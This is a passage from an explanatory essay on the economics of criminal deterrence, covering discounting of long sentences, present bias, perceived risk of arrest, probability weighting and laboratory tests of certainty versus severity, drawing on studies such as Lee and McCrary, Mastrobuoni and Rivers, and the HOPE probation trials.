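When a court adds five years to a five-year sentence, the offender serves the extra years last. Someone considering a burglary today would not begin serving them for at least five years, and most people care less about distant events than about near ones, which economists call discounting. Discounting could explain why lengthening already long sentences deters so few people, even if offenders do not enjoy risk.

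### What a distant year in prison is worth

In the standard model, exponential discounting, a person multiplies the value of anything t years away by δ^t. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more impatience. At 0.9, a year in prison that starts a year from now counts as 0.9 of a year that starts today, and one that starts in two years counts as 0.81. If every year in prison is equally unpleasant and the sentence begins at once, the felt length of a sentence of s years is

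D(s) = 1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(s−1) = (1 − δ^s) / (1 − δ).

| Yearly discount factor | Felt length of 5 years | Felt length of 10 years | Effect of doubling the sentence | Effect of doubling the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 5.00 | 10.00 | +100% | +100% |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 6.51 | +59% | +100% |
| 0.74 | 2.99 | 3.66 | +22% | +100% |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 2.00 | +3% | +100% |

The last two columns give the change in p × D(s), the expected sanction as the offender feels it. If the chance of prison is 10 percent and the discount factor is 0.5, a five-year sentence has an expected felt length of 0.194 years. Doubling the sentence raises this only to 0.200, while doubling the probability raises it to 0.388.

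Impatience makes a likely prison term less frightening, since five years feel like 1.94 years. But a given percentage increase in the probability of punishment still raises the felt sanction by the same percentage, while an increase in the length of the term raises it less than proportionally.

Discounting also limits how much any prison sentence can deter. However long the sentence, an offender with a yearly discount factor of δ weighs it as at most 1/(1 − δ) years, which is 10 years if δ is 0.9 and only 2 years if δ is 0.5. If the chance of prison is 10 percent, no sentence can deter an offender with the lower discount factor from a crime he values at more than 0.2 years of freedom. The argument for rare, heavy penalties depends on being able to increase the penalty without limit, but discounting caps how heavy a prison term can seem to an impatient offender.

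### When the first year is the worst

The formula assumes that each year in prison is as bad as the one before. In *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, Polinsky and Shavell (1999) considered what happens if prison becomes easier or harder to bear with time. They compared making a ten-year sentence 20 percent longer with making it 20 percent more likely, which raises the chance of punishment from 50 to 60 percent. The numbers measure expected unpleasantness and can be compared only within a row.

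| How the offender experiences prison | Starting point | 20% longer | 20% likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year equally bad | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Each year worse than the last (total = years squared) | 50 | 72 | 60 |
| First year 200, later years 10 each | 145 | 155 | 174 |
| Every year equally bad, discount factor 0.8 | 22.3 | 23.3 | 26.8 |

Certainty therefore has the advantage if each year in prison is easier than the last, or if the years are equally hard and offenders discount the future. Severity has the advantage if each year is harder than the last and offenders do not discount. If each year is harder and offenders do discount, the result depends on how impatient they are. For example, if total unpleasantness before discounting equals the square of the years served, doubling a five-year sentence raises the discounted expected sanction by 188 percent at an annual discount factor of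 0.9, but by only 80 percent at 0.74. Doubling the probability of punishment raises it by 100 percent in both cases.

Polinsky and Shavell thought that white-collar offenders, for example, probably suffer mainly from going to prison at all, because their loss of reputation and earning power may depend little on the length of the sentence.

Discounting also affects the cost of long sentences. Suppose offenders have a discount factor of about 0.71 and the state has one of about 0.95. If the state lengthens a sentence from four years to five, Polinsky and Shavell calculate that it can lower the probability of punishment only from 30 to 27.3 percent without weakening deterrence. At $30,000 per prisoner per year, the expected prison cost of each offense rises from about $33,500 to $37,200, because offenders discount the fifth year much more heavily than the state does. If offenders were as patient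 as the state, the longest sentence would again be the cheapest.

### Present bias

Under exponential discounting, a delay of a year matters equally whether it begins now or in ten years. Many people instead give extra weight to what happens now over anything later. Economists usually model this present bias by multiplying everything in the future by a further factor, β, which is less than 1. The weights on successive periods are then

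1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Crime often brings an immediate gain and a delayed penalty, so present bias makes it more attractive. Suppose a theft brings in $1,000 today and carries a 25 percent chance of a penalty a year later that is as bad as losing $6,000. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no present bias, the expected penalty is equivalent to losing 0.25 × $6,000 × 0.9 = $1,350 today, so the person does not steal. If he also has a present-bias factor β of 0.6, that falls to $1,350 × 0.6 = $810, which is less than the gain, so he steals.

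The same person may have sincerely planned to stay honest. A year before the opportunity arises, the gain and the penalty are both in the future, so β reduces both. He values the gain at $540 and the expected penalty at $729, and intends not to steal. He changes his mind when he can take the money immediately. An exponential discounter would not reverse his decision just because time had passed.

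If the penalty followed immediately, its expected value would be the full $1,500 and he would not steal. Present bias is therefore a reason for prompt punishment, or celerity, which Beccaria had defended by appeal to the association of ideas. Present bias adds less to the case for certainty over severity, because when the whole penalty lies in the future, β shrinks every part of it by the same proportion. Doubling the sentence and doubling the probability then have the same relative effects as before.

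Another common formula, hyperbolic discounting, gives an outcome t years away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a higher k means more impatience. This weight falls steeply at first and more slowly later. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (Wang and Pei, 2019) applied it to prison terms for drunk driving. The paper's formula implies that a prison term that starts after t years must be 1 + kt times as long to feel as bad as one that starts immediately. With a year's delay, the term must be twice as long if k is 1 and five times as long if k is 4.

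### The eighteenth birthday in Florida

Lee and McCrary found hardly any drop in felony arrests when young people in Florida turned 18 and became subject to the adult courts. They estimated that an adult arrest led to an average of 207 days in custody, compared with 63 for a juvenile arrest. Most of this time is only months away, so ordinary impatience should not make it seem unimportant. Even with a yearly discount factor of 0.74, the discounted time in custody would roughly triple at 18.

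Lee and McCrary built a model of offenders who choose each day whether to commit a crime. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the model predicted that the odds of arrest would fall by about 94 percent at 18, and even with a factor of 0.01 it predicted a fall of about 79 percent. To match even the largest drop consistent with their data, about 11 percent, the model needed a daily discount factor of 0.71, at which a punishment a week away counts for 9 percent as much as one today. These figures depend on how many crimes are barely worthwhile to the offender. When Lee and McCrary loosened their assumptions about that number, their best estimate still implied extreme impatience, but they could not statistically rule out more patient offenders.

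In *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, an earlier version of the paper, Lee and McCrary (2005) thought it unlikely that offenders see almost no difference between 2 and 20 years in prison. They preferred present bias as an explanation, and showed that a β of 0.05 could account for small effects when stays are short. If the first week in custody counts fully and each later week counts for a twentieth as much, tripling a stay from one week to three raises its felt length from 1 week to 1.1. Tripling a sentence from two years to six would still make it feel about 2.7 times as long, leaving aside any other discounting. Since most stays after an arrest were short, few of the young people would have felt much change.

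They also considered whether the gains from most crimes are so large that no realistic change in punishment would matter. They could not rule this out but found it unconvincing, because offenders would then also respond little to police, and other research found that they respond considerably. They also raised a simpler possibility, that young people do not know how much penalties increase at 18. Hjalmarsson's survey suggests that many do not. The Florida study is therefore good evidence that the increase in penalties deterred few people, but weak evidence that impatience was the reason.

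### How impatient were Italy's released prisoners?

The prisoners Italy released in 2006 were more likely to know what punishment they faced, since each had a known amount of suspended time to serve if he committed another serious crime. In *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016) used this to estimate how heavily the prisoners discounted the future. They followed the prisoners for 17 months, and about 22 percent returned to prison in that time.

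The suspended time would come after the sentence for the new crime, so it was further away for men who expected a longer new sentence. Mastrobuoni and Rivers used each man's original sentence as a guide to his next one. Each extra month of suspended time lowered the chance of returning to prison by 1.46 percentage points among men with original sentences of less than a year, by 0.50 points among those with sentences of one to two years, and by close to zero among those with sentences of more than six years.

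From this pattern they estimated a yearly discount factor of 0.74, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 0.83. Most estimates for the general population lie between 0.7 and 1, so the prisoners were fairly but not extraordinarily impatient. At a discount factor of 0.74, doubling a ten-year sentence makes it feel only 5 percent worse.

This estimate may also explain why the Italian threat seemed much more effective than California's three-strikes law. Mastrobuoni and Rivers calculated that a 10 percent increase in sentence length reduced reoffending by 4.5 percent in Italy and 0.55 percent in California. But the Italian pardon lengthened the expected sentence by 37 percent and the California law by 313 percent, and most of California's extra years were far in the future. After discounting, the increases were 18 percent in Italy and 24 percent in California. The effects were then much closer,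 with a 10 percent increase in the discounted sentence reducing reoffending by 9.3 percent in Italy and 7.2 percent in California. The comparison relies on the original estimate for California, though Roodman doubted that any of that effect was deterrence.

Mastrobuoni and Rivers could not separate impatience from getting used to prison, because both make the later years of a sentence deter less. They assumed that every year is equally unpleasant, and cited research that found no link between time served and prisoners' depression or anxiety. The distinction may not matter to a legislature, since long sentences have diminishing returns either way.

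A more serious objection is that men with long original sentences had usually committed worse crimes. They may have responded less to the threat because they differed from the other men, as Drago and his colleagues had suggested, rather than because the extra time was further away. The model accounts for the possibility that men with longer sentences are more inclined to crime in general, but it does not rule out that they care less about prison.

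Mastrobuoni and Rivers found no sign of hyperbolic discounting, but their data included almost no one facing a sentence of only a few months, so they could not test whether the prisoners gave special weight to the present. Their result is therefore compatible with the present bias that Lee and McCrary proposed for Florida.

### Impatient children and later crime

Another way to study impatience is to measure it before people become offenders. In 1966, researchers asked 13-year-olds across the Stockholm area whether they would rather have a sum of money now or ten times as much in five years (about $140 or $1,400 in current prices). About 13 percent preferred the smaller sum, which implies an annual discount factor below about 0.63, and roughly half of those children were certain of their choice.

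In *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior*, Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues (2014) linked the criminal records of 6,749 boys up to age 31 to their answers about whether they would take money now or wait. Overall, 29.1 percent were convicted. After controlling for intelligence and for parents' income and education, boys who were certain they would wait were 9.3 percentage points less likely to be convicted than those who were certain they would take the money now. Åkerlund and colleagues describe this as a 32 percent reduction, but that is relative to the average for all the boys. The reduction is smaller relative to the most impatient group, whose conviction rate was above average.

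Boys who were certain they wanted the money now were more likely to be convicted later than the patient ones, but those who would "probably" take it were not. Impatience also predicted whether a boy would ever be convicted much better than it predicted how many crimes he would commit.

These results do not show that impatient people commit crimes because they disregard punishment. The link weakened by about 40 percent when Åkerlund and colleagues controlled for the boys' later schooling, so it may arise partly because impatient boys leave school earlier and have worse prospects for legal work. A child might also have taken the smaller sum because he did not trust anyone to pay him in five years.

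*Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of adults, nearly all with criminal convictions. It concluded that a preference for small immediate rewards is associated with crime in general, but found only a tenuous link with violence. Most of the studies measured impatience after the participants had offended, so prison or drug use could have caused some of that impatience.

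### Small penalties that come quickly

If delay is a main reason long sentences deter so little, small penalties should work well when they are prompt and nearly certain. Several programs for people on probation, who serve a sentence outside prison under supervision, are based on this idea.

The New Jersey fine-payment experiment known as "the miracle of the cells" divided probationers into three groups. One group remained on ordinary probation. Another received notice that they had violated probation and could go to jail. The third received the same notice along with closer supervision and community service. Both groups that received the notice were much more likely to pay than the first, and the supervision and community service made no clear difference, so the threat of jail probably caused the increase. But the notice made jail both more likely and more immediate, so the experiment cannot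 show how much the immediacy mattered.

The best-known program of this kind is Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, which Judge Steven Alm started in Honolulu in 2004. Previously, probationers could often fail several drug tests or miss several appointments without consequence before a judge sent them to prison for years. Under HOPE, they called a hotline every weekday morning to find out whether they had to take a drug test that day. Anyone who failed was arrested on the spot, usually saw a judge within a few days, and spent a few days in jail.

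Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated HOPE in 2009 with a randomized trial of 493 probationers. Over a year, 13 percent of the HOPE group's drug tests were positive, compared with 46 percent in the group on ordinary probation. People in the HOPE group were also less likely to be arrested for a new crime (21 percent, compared with 47 percent) and spent about half as many days in prison.

The US Justice Department then paid for a larger trial, with more than 1,500 probationers in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The counties followed the Hawaiian model fairly closely. Pamela Lattimore and her colleagues reported in 2016 that about 40 percent of the HOPE group were arrested again, compared with about 44 percent of those on ordinary probation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

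South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety program, which began in 2005, has a better record. People arrested for or convicted of alcohol-related offenses, mostly drunk driving, had to stop drinking and either take a breath test every morning and evening or wear a bracelet that detected alcohol. Anyone who failed went straight to jail, usually for a day or two. Participants passed more than 99 percent of the breath tests. Beau Kilmer and his colleagues estimated from the program's gradual spread across counties that it reduced arrests for repeat drunk driving by 12 percent and for domestic violence by 9 percent. Both figures cover whole counties, including people who were not in the program. They are less reliable than estimates from a randomized trial, because counties that joined early may have been changing in other ways.

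### What the failed replication means for the theory

HOPE threatened jail for failed drug tests and missed appointments, but it did not make arrest for burglary more likely or quicker. For HOPE to reduce burglary, probationers had to use fewer drugs and commit fewer burglaries as a result, or become more law-abiding in general. The lack of a clear effect on arrests is evidence against this spillover to other crimes, and weaker evidence on whether prompt penalties reduce the conduct they punish. In South Dakota, the punished conduct and the target crime were much more closely linked, because drunk driving requires drinking.

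The comparison groups may also have differed. HOPE replaced very lax enforcement in Honolulu. If probation officers in the four counties already responded more reliably to violations, the program would have changed less there. Alm argued that the counties had not properly reproduced his approach. Either explanation may be right, but supporters cannot count every success as evidence for prompt punishment if they attribute every failure to local conditions. After the larger trial, Hawaii's fall in arrests is no longer good evidence that quick, small sanctions generally reduce crime.

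The trial does not refute discounting, which explains why a tenth year in prison adds little. It also doesn't clearly test present bias, because the two formulas give different predictions about the effect of speed. With a β of 0.6 and a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a penalty has a weight of 0.60 if it comes in two days and 0.57 if it comes in six months. Bringing it forward barely changes its weight, because both dates count as "later". Under the hyperbolic formula with a k of 4, the same change raises the weight from 0.33 to 0.98. A program like HOPE could therefore fail with people who strongly favor the present, if they already count two days as "later".

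An Australian study that Sebalo and colleagues summarize raises a similar doubt. It followed 204 people in a drug court, about half of them under intensive supervision. Intensive supervision was associated with less drug use only among participants who tended to choose larger, later rewards. The impatient participants were about as likely to use drugs under either kind of supervision. If impatience were the main obstacle to deterrence, closer supervision should have helped them most.

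## Perceived risk and the neglect of small probabilities

Probationers in a program such as HOPE know that a failed drug test leads to jail within days. Most people who consider committing a crime know much less about their chances of being punished, and deterrence depends on what they believe those chances are. If a city doubles the share of burglars it catches and no burglar notices, it will lock up more burglars without deterring any more burglaries. Most studies of police and sentencing, however, measure actual enforcement rather than offenders' estimates of it.

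### How accurate people's beliefs are

Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, tested whether people know how crime is punished where they live. They telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States and asked how certain, severe and swift punishment was in their county for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary. They compared the answers with ten years of official records. Of the 20 resulting estimates of the link between actual and perceived punishment, two were positive and statistically significant, one was negative and significant, and 17 were indistinguishable from zero. Even if there were no link, about one in 20 would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

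Beliefs about the police were no more accurate. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Gary Kleck* describes a related analysis in which residents of counties with more police thought arrest was slightly less likely than residents of counties with fewer police did.

Kleck (2016), in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, accused economists of overlooking this evidence. More than 80 percent of the deterrence research in economics journals compares whole populations, such as cities or states, and relies on the assumption that real and perceived risks are closely linked. Kleck thought this assumption almost certainly wrong. If Kleck is right, police must reduce crime mainly by means other than deterrence, such as locking up active offenders.

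That conclusion goes further than the survey allows. Most of the people surveyed would never consider robbing anyone, so they had no reason to know how often robbers go to prison. They also answered questions about a countywide average. A robber who sees three officers on the corner does not need that average to judge his own risk, and the Danish men whose DNA the police had taken knew that their own risk had changed.

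Apel's review of the research on these beliefs, *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, concludes that people know the legal punishments imperfectly but notice changes in enforcement, especially for behavior that concerns them personally. Beliefs are more accurate in surveys that ask young people or offenders about common offenses, such as marijuana use.

People may also misjudge the size of a risk but correctly perceive whether it is rising or falling. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* examines this possibility using coherent arbitrariness, an idea from behavioral economics. Someone asked for the chance of arrest after a burglary may pick 20 percent or 60 percent almost at random, but still raise that estimate sensibly when patrols increase. A comparison of counties at one time would then find no link between real and perceived risk, even though every resident would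 respond to a change.

Kleck's results are a more serious problem for changes that offenders can't easily see. A burglar may notice more patrols, but he is unlikely to notice that prosecutors now take 60 percent of burglary cases to court instead of 50 percent, or that a legislature has added two years to the sentence for burglary.

### What offenders learn from experience

Offenders have a source of information that most telephone respondents lack, which is what happened the last time they broke the law. Researchers usually describe this learning with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. Suppose a young man thinks that police catch 20 percent of burglars, and he holds this belief as firmly as if he had watched ten burglaries and seen two arrests. Adding his own experience to that imaginary record gives

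new estimate = (2 + his arrests) / (10 + his burglaries).

If he burgles one house and gets away with it, his estimate falls to 2/11, or 18.2 percent. If the police arrest him, it rises to 3/11, or 27.3 percent. An arrest changes his estimate more than an escape does, but escapes are more common, and ten escapes in a row would bring the estimate down to 2/20, or 10 percent.

An experienced burglar may start from the same 20 percent but hold it as firmly as if he had seen 20 arrests in 100 burglaries. One more burglary then changes his estimate to 19.8 percent if he escapes and 20.8 percent if he is arrested. The formula therefore implies that an arrest changes a beginner's estimate much more than a veteran's.

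Offenders revise their estimates of the risk of arrest with experience. In national surveys, Lance Lochner found that young men who offended without being arrested lowered their estimates, while those who were arrested raised them. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga surveyed high-risk young people in Denver and found that their current beliefs about risk combined earlier beliefs with new experience of crime and arrest, as Bayes' rule requires.

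The most detailed figures come from Pathways to Desistance, a project that interviewed 1,354 serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix over seven years. In *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, Anwar and Loughran (2011) estimated that being arrested after committing one crime raises an offender's perceived chance of being caught by 6.3 percent, compared with escaping arrest. Someone who would otherwise have put his risk at 20 percent would put it at about 21 percent if the figure means percent, or 26 percent if it means percentage points, so the effect is small either way. More experienced offenders responded less, as the formula predicts. Schubert and Mulvey, in *On Deterrence*, report that perceived risk in this group falls when a crime goes undetected.

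Anwar and Loughran also found that an arrest for an aggressive crime raised the perceived risk of crimes committed for money, though perhaps by slightly less than it raised the perceived risk of aggressive crimes. This finding partly supports Nagin's objection to Levitt's test of arrest rates, which assumed that offenders judge the risk of each crime separately.

Some offenders may draw the opposite lesson from an arrest. *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence* (Entorf, 2012) cites research by Alex Piquero and Greg Pogarsky on people who, having been punished once, think another punishment is unlikely to follow soon. This is the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of expecting black at roulette because red has just come up. Perceived risk rose on average in the Pathways data, so this mistake cannot be the usual response there, but it may be one reason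 the increase was so small.

The Pathways offenders' beliefs about the certainty of punishment seem to have mattered more than the severity of the punishment they had received. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) reports that reoffending was strongly tied to how likely the young people thought arrest was. Those placed in institutions averaged 1.2 new arrests a year, compared with 0.63 for those on probation, but courts had sent the higher-risk offenders to institutions. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers compared similar people, and longer stays did not reduce reoffending. These comparisons measure the effect of having been punished, so they provide little evidence of how a threat of longer confinement would affect others. The link with perceived risk is also only a correlation, since someone who has already decided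 to give up crime may see arrest as more likely.

Because most crimes go undetected, offenders who overestimate their risk of arrest tend to lower their estimate with experience. Loughran and colleagues suggest that police could slow this decline by keeping people uncertain about the chance of detection in particular places or for particular crimes. An offender who doesn't know where police are patrolling this week learns less about the current risk from having avoided arrest last week.

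### Why rare penalties should be frightening

So far the difficulty has been that people do not know the probability. Even when they do, they may not use it as expected utility theory assumes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people choosing between gambles usually act as if small probabilities were larger than stated and large ones smaller. Economists describe this with a probability weighting function, which converts a stated probability p into the weight w(p) that it receives in a decision. One widely used version, by the economist Drazen Prelec, is

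w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

where α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the weights depart from the true probabilities, and β shifts the whole curve up or down. If α and β are both 1, w(p) equals p and people use probabilities correctly. Dhami and al-Nowaihi illustrate the function with α = 0.5 and β = 1. For a 1 percent chance, −ln p is 4.61, its square root is 2.15, and exp(−2.15) is 0.117. The person treats a 1 percent chance almost as if it were 12 percent.

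The table applies these values to four fines that all have an expected value of $1,000.

| Chance of the fine | Fine | Weight in the decision | Weight × fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,000 | 0.435 | $870 |
| 10% | $10,000 | 0.219 | $2,190 |
| 1% | $100,000 | 0.117 | $11,700 |
| 0.1% | $1,000,000 | 0.072 | $72,200 |

If people weight probabilities in this way, rare, heavy fines should deter far better than common, light ones. In prospect theory, each additional dollar lost also hurts somewhat less than the one before, which weakens the effect but does not reverse it. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimate, a $100,000 fine feels about 7.6 times as bad as a $10,000 fine, and a 1 percent chance of the larger fine is still about four times as strong a threat as a 10 percent chance of the smaller one.

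The function also predicts that a modest improvement in detection will do little to deter people when detection is rare. Doubling the chance of a fine from 1 to 2 percent raises its weight by only 18 percent, from 0.117 to 0.138, whereas doubling the fine makes it feel about 84 percent worse, by the same estimate of how people experience losses. Raising the probability has more effect than raising the fine by the same proportion only when punishment is already very likely. For example, raising the probability by a tenth, from 90 to 99 percent, increases its weight by 25 percent.

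The best-known account of how people misjudge small risks implies that rare, heavy penalties should deter more than frequent, light ones. Yet popular explanations of why certainty matters more than severity often cite this misjudgment. If certainty does deter more, something else must outweigh or prevent the effect that account describes.

### When people disregard small risks

One possibility is that people round tiny risks down to zero. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted", a line Entorf quotes. Prelec's function does not allow for unlikely events being ignored. With α = 0.5, it gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of 2.4 percent, which seems too high given that people cross roads despite the small risk of being killed. Dhami and al-Nowaihi allowed for people who ignore such chances.

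Even a very large fine won't deter someone who ignores the chance of paying it. But once that chance rises just above the level he ignores, he may start to overweight it. The best policy for such a person could be to make detection likely enough for him to notice and then rely on a heavy penalty. The tendency to round small probabilities down to zero is therefore a reason against the most extreme version of Becker's proposal, but it doesn't show that certainty is better than severity in general.

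An experiment on cheating by Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) fits this pattern. Participants reported their own scores on a five-minute quiz, and the experimenters varied the chance of a check and the penalty for lying. When the chance of a check was 1 percent, changing the penalty made no apparent difference. Higher chances brought behavior closer to how participants acted when every score was checked. But someone who weighed a 1 percent risk correctly might not have responded either, because at that probability raising a fine from $5 to $10 adds only 5 cents to the expected loss.

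People may also underweight rare events that they learn about from experience. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and his colleagues gave people choices such as losing 3 points for sure or taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average. About a third of the participants who read the probabilities gambled, compared with about 70 percent of those who had to learn about the two options by drawing sample outcomes from each. Many in the second group had drawn only a few outcomes, and someone who draws from the gamble seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss.

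Offenders are mostly in the second situation. If the chance of arrest is 5 percent per burglary, 60 percent of people who commit ten burglaries will never have been arrested, and many of them will conclude that the risk is close to zero. The minority who have been arrested may come to overestimate it. Even when a rare, heavy penalty and a common, light one have the same expected loss, far fewer offenders experience the heavy one or know someone who has. An enforcer who relies on the heavy penalty has to persuade people by announcing it, and their own experience will usually contradict the announcement.

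A third possibility is that offenders are optimistic about themselves. A burglar may know that police catch one burglar in ten and still believe that he is too careful to be among them. If he puts his own risk at 2 percent, the enforcer has to impose five times the penalty to threaten him as much as if he accepted the average. This optimism weakens every threat, but it does not by itself favor certainty over severity. If he always divides the true risk by five, doubling either that risk or the penalty doubles the expected penalty he perceives. Optimism favors certainty only if some forms of detection are hard to dismiss. A burglar may think he can outrun a patrol, but he will find it harder to believe that his DNA cannot identify him.

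Entorf derives offenders' optimism from probability weighting. People overweight small chances of a gain, so an offender should overestimate his chance of success and underestimate his chance of being caught. This argument holds only for crimes that are likely to fail. When the chance of getting away with a crime is 90 percent, the research on probability weighting implies that offenders give that chance too little weight.

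### Strong emotions and probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency, when an outcome arouses strong emotion, to focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. This is different from rounding a small risk to zero. A parent who has just read about a kidnapping, for example, may feel nearly as afraid at odds of one in a million as at one in a thousand.

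Sunstein drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful but harmless electric shock.

| Typical amount people would pay | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| To avoid the shock | $7 | $10 |

The answers for the money roughly followed the odds, but making the shock 99 times as likely raised the answer by less than 50%.

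This finding favors making penalties frightening rather than likely. If potential offenders fear prison as these participants feared the shock, a small chance of prison will deter them almost as well as a large one, and the enforcer can save money on police. Becker also argued for rare, heavy penalties, but his argument relies on offenders' calculations rather than their fear.

Fear does not clearly favor longer sentences, however, since a person may fear going to prison at all, whatever the length of the term. A police car across the street can also make arrest feel as vivid as any prison term, in which case emotion favors certainty. Emotion can attach to the gain as well. A man who is furious with a rival, or who badly needs drugs, may think only about what the crime would give him and disregard both the chance and the size of the penalty. Probability neglect is therefore compatible with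 almost any ranking of certainty and severity unless we know which outcome the offender has in mind.

### Laboratory tests at equal expected loss

In laboratory experiments, researchers can remove uncertainty about the risk by telling participants the exact probability and penalty. They can then compare a smaller, more likely fine with a larger, less likely one that has the same expected value.

Michael Block and Vernon Gerety published such an experiment in 1995. Their participants, some of them students and others prisoners, played sellers who could illegally agree on prices and risked a fine if caught. Friesen (2009) reports in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* that the students responded more to larger fines than to equivalent increases in the chance of detection, while the prisoners responded more to the chance of detection.

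When Block and Gerety measured attitudes to risk with hypothetical gambles, they found no difference between the two groups. This does not support Becker's explanation that offenders like risk and other people avoid it. Either the hypothetical questions were a poor measure or the prisoners responded to detection for another reason.

In an experiment with 139 students at the University of Queensland, Friesen used real money to measure both compliance and attitudes to risk. Participants first made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Based on these choices, Friesen classified 83 percent of them as risk-averse, 13 percent as risk-neutral and only 4 percent as risk-loving. Then, in each of 30 rounds, they received a profit and decided whether to pay the cost of complying with a regulation or break it and risk a fine. At the end, Friesen paid them for one lottery and one round, picked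 at random.

Suppose a participant has $16 and complying costs $4. A $10 fine with a 30 percent chance of inspection and a $15 fine with a 20 percent chance both have an expected value of $3. A risk-neutral participant breaks the rule in both cases because he saves a dollar on average. Someone whose utility is the square root of his money gets a utility of 3.46 from complying. Breaking the rule gives him an expected utility of 3.53 under the smaller fine and 3.40 under the larger one, so only the larger fine makes him comply.

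Friesen found that increasing severity deterred more than an equivalent increase in certainty, as one would expect when so many participants are risk-averse. This contradicts the research on real crime less directly than it may seem, because her participants knew the exact probability of inspection, faced the fine within about an hour, and risked no job or reputation. People outside the laboratory may respond more to certainty because long sentences extend far into the future, because they don't notice changes in sentences, or because arrest itself harms them. If so, certainty's advantage should disappear in an experiment like hers. The result does count against the idea that people in general have a basic tendency to respond more to certainty than to severity.

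Other experiments with students had different results. Lisa Anderson and Sarah Stafford punished participants who failed to contribute to a common fund, and found that contributions responded more to the size of the penalty than to its probability. In an experiment on pollution permits, James Murphy and John Stranlund changed the probability of detection while keeping the expected penalty the same, and saw no change in compliance. Nagin and Pogarsky found a stronger effect of certainty, but Friesen doubts that their increases in probability and penalty were equivalent. A large increase in the probability of detection could easily deter more than a small increase in the penalty, and that would not show which works better.

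To test the role of attitudes to risk, Nagin and the legal scholar Christoph Engel later designed an experiment in which neither stigma nor impatience could explain the results. Risk-averse participants responded more to severity than to certainty, as theory predicts. Theory also predicts that risk-seeking participants will respond more to certainty, but they did so only when the sanction was so frequent and severe that the offense lost money on average, and not when it broke even or made money.

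This damages the theory less than it first appears to. If the only choice is whether to offend, someone who enjoys risk will commit any offense that pays on average, and replacing the fine with a larger but less likely one of the same expected value won't change that. But it does weaken Becker's explanation of why certainty affects real crime more than severity does. When most offenders escape and the typical offense pays, a taste for risk would give them no particular reason to respond to a slightly higher chance of being caught.

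## How much compliance sanctions explain

Most people never rob anyone, and most taxes get paid. Estimates of how much of this compliance is due to fear of punishment range from hardly any to nearly all, largely because researchers have answered different questions.

### Three meanings of "share"

One can ask what would happen if all enforcement stopped, or what a small change would do, such as auditing 2 percent of taxpayers instead of 1 percent. One can also ask how far differences in fear of punishment explain why, under the same enforcement, some people offend and others do not.

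The answers can be very different for the same law. Suppose every driver in a city is certain that the police will tow any car left outside the fire station, so nobody parks there. If the towing stopped, the space would soon be full, so sanctions explain all of the compliance if the question is about abolishing them. But they explain none of it if the question is about a small change, because a 10 percent higher towing fee would have no effect when nobody parks there now. They also can't explain differences between drivers, because all the drivers behave alike.

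Even the question about abolition has no single answer when people have more than one reason to obey. The table shows how many people would steal in an invented town where 100 have the chance.

| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| With conscience | 10 | 20 |
| Without conscience | 20 | 80 |

In a town where sanctions and conscience together keep 70 people from stealing, sanctions alone would stop 60 of them, or 86 percent. Abolishing sanctions but keeping conscience would lead only 10 more people to steal, or 14 percent. The figures for conscience are the same, so the two shares total 171 percent by the first method and 29 percent by the second. Neither total is 100 percent because many people have two reasons to obey, either of which would be enough.

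The chance of detection and the size of a fine can interact in the same way. Finland doubled its fixed fines, mostly for traffic offenses, in September 2015. According to the University of Helsinki's *Speeding decreased after fixed fines were increased*, the share of cars photographed by speed cameras then fell by almost a third. At measuring stations where the police had no cameras, the share of cars more than 10 km/h over the limit fell by only about 9 percent, from 12.2 to 11.1 percent. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things and other changes took place in the same period. But if the heavier fine worked better where drivers expected a camera, part of the improvement came from the fine and the camera together and can't be divided between them.

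Conscience may also depend on punishment. In *General Prevention* (1952), Andenaes, a Norwegian professor of criminal law, argued that punishment not only frightens people but also strengthens their moral inhibitions, by expressing society's disapproval, and makes obedience a habit. He thought inhibition and habit more valuable than fear because they work even when a person knows they won't be caught. He expected the full effect of weaker punishment to take a generation or more to appear. If he was right, abolishing sanctions in the invented town would raise the number of thieves from 10 to 20 at once, and then slowly toward 80 as people's scruples faded. Real interruptions in policing are far too short to reveal the second increase.

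### When the police disappear

The most famous interruption of policing came in September 1944, when the Germans arrested the Danish police. According to the Copenhagen Post's *September 19 police are arrested* (2014), they arrested 1,967 officers and sent them to concentration camps. An unarmed watch corps took over and achieved little except when it caught someone in the act.

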